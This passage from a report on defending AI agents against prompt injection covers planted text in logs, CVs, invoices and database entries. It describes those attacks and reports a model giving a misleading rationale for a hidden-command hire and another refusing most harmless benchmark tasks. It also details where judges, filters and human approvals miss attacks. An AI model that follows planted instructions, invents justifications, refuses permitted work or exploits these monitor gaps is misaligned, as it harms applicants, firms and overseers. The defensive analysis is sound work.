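Security teams get more alerts than they can investigate, so a model may summarise them and suggest which to examine first. The attack on repair agents used logs to cause a harmful change, but an intruder who writes to security logs might want nobody to act.

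*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) presents an agent that investigates access to a decoy, a storage area that no legitimate user has any reason to open. The intruder chooses the names of the files he requests and the text his program uses to identify itself, and the cloud provider copies both into its log word for word. He could use a file name to claim that the requests were part of a scheduled test. An agent that believed the claim might report the intrusion as harmless, and the alert would then get lower priority.

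The agent groups events into sessions using only details that the provider records itself, so planted text can't change which events belong together, but it could still change how the agent explains them. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend protection that includes shortening such text and marking it as data, and they say their prototype lacks it. They analyze planted text as a risk and don't report a successful attack. They tested the agent on ten scenarios, such as listing and deleting files, and it fully reconstructed nine.

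### Credit and insurance

There appears to be no publicly documented case of planted text changing a credit or insurance decision, but such text could reach the models used in these decisions. A lender's model might read the transfer descriptions on an applicant's bank statement, and the test at bunq showed that anyone who sends the applicant money can write them. An insurer's model might read a claimant's letter or a garage's repair estimate.

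Traditional credit scores are less exposed to instructions embedded in text because a statistical formula calculates them from fixed fields, such as the number of missed payments. The risk grows when a lender adds a language model that reads free text. Lenders and insurers seldom publish individual decisions, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

### Why a wrong decision is hard to notice

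If a hidden line gets a weak candidate one of the charity's five interviews, no money goes missing, and weak candidates also get interviews in honest recruitment. The applicant who should have come fifth receives the same rejection as 94 other people, and she can't tell from it that someone took her place.

A surprising rating of a CV is poor evidence of manipulation, because reasonable judgements of the same CV differ so much. In Mu and colleagues' study, three experienced people all agreed on whether a candidate was a match in only 41% of cases, compared with the 25% expected if each had tossed a coin. On 463 pairs with no attack, a DeepSeek model accepted 80.3% of candidates, while Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 19.9%.

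An employer can't easily learn from results either, because it never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done. Banks have the same problem with the loans they refuse, and conferences with the papers they turn down.

A manipulated approval does not always take a place from another applicant. If an insurer pays every claim that meets its conditions, the insurer bears the loss from a manipulated approval, so it has a reason to look for one. Where places are limited, the loss falls mainly on a rejected applicant who can't see the other applications, while the organisation that could investigate has lost little.

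### Whether a signature makes the decision human

Organisations often respond to these concerns by having a person approve the result. The argument for this is reasonable, since a recruiter, for example, can reject a model's suggestion, knows things that are not in the file, and has to answer for the choice. A recruiter who reads the applications herself and uses the model's score as a second opinion is still the one making the decision.

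A recruiter's sign-off on a ranked list of applicants is a much weaker safeguard if she sees only the top five names. She can remove someone who should not be there, but she can't add an applicant whose CV never reached her, and those are usually the applicants a manipulated ranking harms.

The model's explanation can also mislead her about the five she does see. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, tested two versions of Qwen 3 30B on three invented CVs for a data scientist's job. The weakest candidate had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier, but his CV contained a hidden command to choose him. Both versions chose him. The standard version's explanation included experience with Python, which a recruiter could disprove by reading his CV. The version that reasons before answering invented no skills and justified the choice on the grounds that, as a native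 German speaker, he would fit in best at an office in Mannheim.

A recruiter who checked that argument would find that the weaker candidate does speak German. To notice the manipulation, she would have to ask why his German mattered more than the stronger candidate's doctorate. When the hidden command made odder demands, the reasoning version exposed the manipulation by writing that it had "reframed" his basic skills as a strength. Wirth presents these results as a demonstration of what can happen and does not estimate how often it does.

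Checking whether a person is really deciding requires knowing what she reads besides the model's output, whether she has the time and authority to disagree, and how often she does. A recruiter who approves 500 shortlists in a row without a change may have an excellent model, or she may not be reviewing them. To find out which, someone would have to give her a few shortlists with known mistakes and see whether she catches them.

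### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Examples in the regulation's preamble are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Decisions are exempt if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented to them. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

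Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by adding a person's signature. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must provide meaningful oversight.

The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave the applicant a low score. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and gave only a general outline. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

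The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is low. If only the lender's step counted as the decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

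By the same reasoning, a company that sells candidate scores could be making the decision when employers nearly always follow those scores. The judgment doesn't specify how much reliance is enough. It concerned a score that one organisation passed to another, so an employer that runs its own model could argue that its case is different, though the 2018 guidelines would still apply to it.

Article 22 is also of limited use against manipulation. The displaced bookkeeper can contest her rejection, but the article doesn't give her the right to inspect the CV chosen over hers. A human reviewer might find her application good and still have no interview to offer. The article protects only individuals, so a company that loses a contract because of a manipulated supplier ranking can't rely on it.

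### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves and classes many of them as high-risk, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, assess people's creditworthiness, or set prices for life and health insurance. Its high-risk list doesn't include scientific peer review, advertisement review, product recommendations or the ranking of security alerts.

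Companies that develop high-risk systems must design them for human oversight and protect them against inputs made to cause mistakes, which would arguably include hidden text in a CV. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and tell applicants that they are using such a system. The Act also requires developers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These rules come closer than Article 22 to covering what the person who signs a decision is able to do.

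These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit, but the EU postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for recruitment, credit and the other listed uses, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. Until December 2027, an applicant in the EU who suspects that a model wrongly rejected her has to rely mainly on the GDPR and discrimination law.

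Once the duties apply, organisations will have to keep their high-risk systems' logs for at least six months. The logs could help an investigator, depending on what they contain. A record of each score and its time would not reveal a hidden line in a rival candidate's CV. The employer would also need to keep the original file and the text its software extracted, so that someone could compare what the recruiter saw with what the model received.

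## Checks that limit what a manipulated output can do

To prevent a wrong payment, configuration change or decision, an organisation needs a check between the model's output and its effect that the attacker's text cannot also bypass. Good logs help investigators after such an error has occurred.

### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if an attacker cannot get a forbidden action past it by rewording their text. The check still has to examine the proposed action, and the attacker may have supplied part of it, such as an account number.

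The reason for insisting on this is a matter of probability:

P(harm) = P(agent fails) × P(check fails, given that the agent has failed)

Suppose an agent proposes paying 2% of forged invoices, and a check misses 10% of bad payments. If the two fail independently, the firm pays 0.2% of the forgeries. If the wording that deceives the agent also deceives the check, the check misses nearly all of the forgeries the agent proposes paying, and the firm pays nearly 2%. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the system will look for wording that deceives both.

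A check that text can influence may still stop crude attacks, so independence from such text matters most against attackers who adapt. Independence is not enough by itself, because text cannot change a £5,000 payment limit, but a forged invoice for £1,840 will still pass. To assess a check, an engineer can list everything it reads, ask who could have written each item, and then ask whether the check would detect the harm.

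### A second model as judge

Text that manipulates an agent can also manipulate a judge model that reads the same documents. Using a different model as the judge gives only partial protection, because attacks that work on one model often work on others.

Developers can make the judge more independent by restricting what it reads. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge for the company's coding agent that receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the documents the agent has read and the agent's own explanations, because either could mislead the judge. For example, if a file contains an instruction to send passwords to an outside web address and the agent tries to follow it, the judge receives the tool call and the user's messages, which never mention the address, but not the file.

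The full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data, and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as one the user had consented to.

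Google has added a similar judge to its Chrome browser. According to SecurityWeek, the judge receives only metadata about a proposed action, so a web page cannot poison it directly. A page might still influence it through a web address or form entry that the agent copied into the action.

On the invoice run, this kind of judge would receive a clerk's request to process the post, along with the proposed payment of £1,840 to some account. It could block an email of the supplier list to a stranger, but it could not detect that the account number was false without access to the supplier register.

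Gong and Deng's PlanGuard compares an agent's tool calls with a plan made from the user's request alone. Fixed rules block any call to a tool that is not in the plan. If the agent calls a planned tool with unexpected arguments, a judge decides whether the difference is harmless. The attack success rate fell from 72.8% to zero. The rules alone blocked 27% of harmless actions in one group of tests and 38% in the other, and adding the judge cut the overall share to 1.49%.

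PlanGuard's judge also reads the agent's reasoning, which the attacker's text may have shaped. In a payables office, a request to process the post contains no account numbers, so nearly every payment would differ from the plan. The safety of those payments would then depend on the judge, the least independent part of PlanGuard.

### Filters and the benchmarks that test them

A filter has to read the attacker's text, so it cannot be an independent check, though it may still be useful. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a simple filter is all an agent needs. The paper's Sanitizer is a language model that rewrites each tool result before the agent reads it, leaving out anything that looks like a planted instruction.

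They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with 949 attack cases. The table gives results for agents built on GPT-4o. The figures for CaMeL, a design explained below, are the ones its developers published, which Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
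| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |

The detector stopped most attacks but also halved the work the agent completed. The Sanitizer looks far better, since no attacks succeeded and task completion fell by nine percentage points.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then tried stronger attacks on the Sanitizer, using only the messaging tasks. They disguised planted text as routine metadata and, if that failed, had a model rewrite the attack up to ten times using feedback from the defence. The attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose to 30%. Against PromptArmor, a research filter that shares its name with the security vendor, it reached 75.5%. The zero in the table is therefore partly due to the weakness of the earlier attacks.

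They also found faults in the benchmarks. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the set the agent would use. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.25% without any defence. In AgentDojo, some planted text overwrote information the agent needed, such as the bill it had to pay, so even an agent that ignored the attack would fail the task. InjecAgent, the benchmark behind PlanGuard's results, does not measure whether the agent completes the user's task.

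These faults affect how much weight newer results deserve. In AgentSys, a system by Wen and colleagues, separate worker agents read outside text and return only fixed-format fields to the main agent. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time, and the agent completed 64.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 63.5% without the defence. The 4.25% attack success rate on Agent Security Bench is harder to interpret.

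*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach. Before an agent acts, its software reruns the decision with a cleaned version of the retrieved text. If the proposed action changes, the software treats the original text as the likely cause and continues from the cleaned version. In their tests on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded, agents completed 76.1% of tasks under attack, and 2% to 5% of harmless tasks triggered false alarms. But the cleaning removes instructions and keeps relevant evidence, so a forged account number would probably survive it.

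### Narrow credentials and fixed rules

The most reliable way to prevent an agent from taking an action is to withhold permission for it. An agent that drafts payments doesn't need permission to send them or to edit the supplier register. If one set of credentials covers all three, a forged invoice could lead the agent to change a supplier's account details in the register and then pay the new account. Checking the payment against the register wouldn't reveal the fraud, because the details would match. Credentials can also expire when a task ends, so that the agent can't use them if planted text takes effect later.

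Allowlists and value limits restrict the actions an agent can still take. They have to be enforced in software that the agent cannot change, such as the bank's payment settings, and not in the system prompt. A limit on single payments also needs a limit on the daily total, or an attacker can request many small payments.

People tend to widen these rules when they get in the way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of the coding agent's active command-line users had written their own rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python to run, which permits almost anything. A fixed rule doesn't depend on the attacker's text, but it can still allow harmful actions if the person who wrote it made it too broad.

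### Checks by the receiving system

The bank, server or database that receives a request can check it against records the agent can't access. Some banks compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account, which would reveal that a payment to "Harrow Paper" was going to someone else's account. The attacker could respond by opening an account in a similar name. A payables system can go further and refuse any invoice that doesn't match both an order and a delivery note.

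For configuration changes, a server can reject software that lacks a trusted publisher's digital signature. In the log attack on repair agents, this could have blocked packages from the attacker's own source. It would not have stopped the downgrade to a vulnerable version of MySQL, because the old version is genuine and validly signed.

The receiving system's checks are limited because it often receives only the request. For example, a bank can verify who owns an account without knowing whether the firm owes that person anything.

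### Keeping an action reversible

Some bad actions will pass the checks, and staged rollout and delayed settlement give people time to catch them. An engineer can try a new setting on a few servers first, and can also have it expire after a week unless someone renews it. The expiry date is useful against a weakened security setting, which may never trigger a rollback.

A firm can likewise hold the first payment to any new account for three days. The delay does little unless the firm uses it to verify the account, for example by writing to Harrow at its old address to ask whether it has changed banks. An employer can hold its rejection letters until someone has audited a sample, so that it can correct mistaken rejections before applicants lose their places.

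Delay has a cost as well. Suppliers want prompt payment, and a security patch that waits a week leaves every other server exposed.

### Fixing the plan before reading the invoice

An agent can also decide what to do before it reads anything an outsider wrote. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) calls this pattern plan-then-execute. The agent draws up its whole plan from the user's request, and nothing it reads later can add a step.

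CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known design of this kind. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, it builds on his own proposal of 2023 to use two models, a privileged one that plans and a quarantined one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. On the invoice run, CaMeL would work like this:

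1. The clerk asks for payment proposals for the morning's invoices from registered suppliers. The privileged model sees this request and the tool descriptions, but no email or invoice.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. The program fetches the emails, extracts each supplier's tax number, amount and account, looks up the supplier, compares the accounts, and proposes a payment to the account on file.
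3. A separate program, the interpreter, runs these steps. For the extraction, it passes the invoice to the quarantined model, which must return the three values in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their tags, so £1,840 carries a tag showing that it came from an outsider's email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the firm's policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks a person.

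If Harrow's invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return a wrong tax number, amount or account, and the program has no step that sends an email.

The tags are needed because a fixed plan does not protect the values that pass through it. For example, a plan to pay the account listed on an invoice would pay a forger if the invoice were forged, even if every step were followed correctly. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) makes the same point about designs that separate the two models without tracking data.

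Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, write one possible payment policy as a formula:

AG(send_money ⇒ not (recipient_tainted or amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path the plan could take", and a tainted value is one that may come from an untrusted source. The rule would block a forged account number, but it would also block every legitimate invoice, because the amount always comes from the supplier. The firm would have to take the amount from its own purchase order or ask a person to approve it. The firm would also have to decide whether to trust an account that the program looked up using a tax number from the invoice.

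The tags must also be stored with the data. Otherwise, an account number copied from an invoice into the supplier register would look like trusted data.

### What CaMeL costs, and later versions

CaMeL's security results are strong, but sources disagree about how much it reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that performance remains comparable. The GPT-4o figures above suggest a large drop, from 83.0% of tasks completed to 53.6%, although they come from different test runs. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, it completed 49 of 97 tasks and only 6 of the 16 banking tasks. Some failures came from the policies and others from plans that didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might have avoided.

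Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL reduces task completion less with better models. On 112 professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without any policies on data, and a firm that added some would probably see a larger drop.

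Some tasks don't fit the design even with a perfect planner. A repair agent that must follow a runbook can't plan the steps before reading them. The company could let the planner read the runbook as trusted text, but then anyone who can edit the runbook can direct the agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the protection can fail when several protected agents work together. In their test, one agent retrieved job applicants' details from a database, a second summarised them, and a third was to send the summary to a colleague. A planted database entry contained an instruction to send a copy to an outside email address. The second agent put the summary into its instruction to the third, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the copy.

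Multi-CaMeL, a defense for systems with several agents, passes instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. It reduced the share of tasks completed by about three percentage points on average.

Nikolaou and colleagues' addition checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can require an agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. In a test, it caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, but the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to express. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that also checks the agent's code in advance and lets the agent use a full programming language. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026)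 proves that, in a formal model of such systems, changing untrusted data cannot change any value that tests as trusted.

Such a proof covers only what the tags describe. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL trusts the user's first request. If a clerk pastes a supplier's email into that request, any text an attacker planted in the email reaches the planner. The paper also notes that information can leak through side channels, such as how long a step takes.

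### Human approval

A supervisor may know things that no document contains, and she can refuse a payment that breaks no rule but looks odd. She can't see white text hidden on a white background, which the model processes, so an attacker must deceive her some other way. For a rare and expensive action, a careful person with time to investigate may be the best check available.

Most approvals are routine and given with little care. In its report on auto mode, Anthropic says that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness, because most of the requests are probably safe.

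An experiment in the same report is better evidence. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with that judge, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which might explain a low rate but doesn't easily explain why the rate fell as the number of requests grew. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

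People pay more attention to some requests than to others. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. They may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference supports asking for approval less often and covering more of the work in each request.

Approval is an effective check only if the supervisor sees the account and amount that the payment software will use, rather than the model's description of them. She also needs to see the account on file for comparison, the date that record last changed, and a phone number from a source other than the invoice. For a configuration change, an engineer needs the exact difference between the old and new settings and a way to reverse it. Both need enough time to review the request and the authority to refuse it.

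### Better models or limits outside them

Some people expect better-trained models to solve most of the problem, while others think only limits outside the model can be enough. Recent results have strengthened the first view. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, planted instructions succeeded in 36.1% of cases against an unprotected GPT-4.1 and in none of 949 cases against GPT-5.5. Anthropic commissioned a test in which attacks on its latest models, without extra safeguards, succeeded 0.09% of the time. Training also works where nobody can write a rule, and it doesn't confine the agent to a plan.

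The researchers and developers acknowledge limits to these results. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero for GPT-5.5 may reflect weak attacks, and Anthropic's testers had designed their attacks against an older model. Anthropic says that its automated checks do not eliminate risk. Google calls the main planning model in Chrome "inherently vulnerable" to indirect injection, even though it trains the model on known attacks. Training can also reduce the useful work a model does. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

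The argument for limits outside the model is that attackers can exploit even a small failure rate. Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. He values CaMeL because it does not add another model to catch the first one's mistakes. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) calls CaMeL an important advance.

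Proponents of these checks also acknowledge their limits. CaMeL's developers write that prompt injection is not fully solved, that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and that frequent requests for approval wear users out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a quarantined model can still produce text chosen by an attacker, such as a draft reply that carries an injection to a colleague. In a blog post of the same name, Willison (2025) quotes the paper's acknowledgement that its designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

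Much of the disagreement depends on how much damage one successful attack can do and whether anyone can describe the correct action in advance. For small refunds, a model that resists 99% of attacks may be good enough. A firm whose agent can empty its bank account should not rely on a model that ever complies with an attack, and it doesn't need to, because it can easily list the supplier accounts the agent may pay. For payments and configuration changes, the case for limits outside the model is therefore stronger than the case for relying on better models, though better models reduce how often those limits are needed. The case for outside limits is much weaker for decisions that no rule can settle.

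### Checks for each kind of effect

| Check | Configuration changes | Financial transactions | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | Access to one service or to test systems only | Can draft payments but not send them or edit suppliers | Can score cases but not send rejections |
| Allowlists and limits | Approved versions and settings | Approved accounts, with limits per payment and per day | Fixed requirements, such as a licence |
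| Receiving system | Rejects unsigned or forbidden software | Matches account holder, order and delivery | Can confirm facts in a register, but not merit |
| Staging and delay | A few servers first, with an expiry date | A hold on first payments to new accounts | A hold on rejections until an audit |
| Plan fixed in advance | Stops added commands, but not a false diagnosis | Stops added payments, but not a false amount | Little protection, because the text can still change the score |
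| Human approval | The exact change and how to reverse it | The proposed account beside the one on file | The original cases, including rejected ones |

The checks in the last column are the weakest because a decision often has no correct answer to compare with the output. An account number either matches the register or doesn't, and an engineer can test whether a port is open. But no record shows whether an applicant deserves an interview, and experienced recruiters often disagree about it.

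Under CaMeL, the privileged model for the charity that is hiring a bookkeeper might plan to have each CV scored and to invite anyone who gets at least seven out of ten. Hidden text in a CV can't add a step to that plan, but it can raise a score from five to eight. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, because untrusted data selects among paths that the plan already contains. It doesn't violate CaMeL's guarantee, even though the path selected determines whether the applicant is invited.

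Tagging untrusted values doesn't help either. Every score comes from a CV written by an outsider, so a policy that blocked decisions based on untrusted values would block every decision.

The charity can still look up applicants' qualifications in the accountants' register and show the model only the text that a person would see on the page. It can also ask a recruiter to rate ten of the 100 CVs without seeing the model's scores. That would help to reveal a model that is wrong about many applicants, but if only one CV contained a hidden line, the sample would have a 10% chance of including it.
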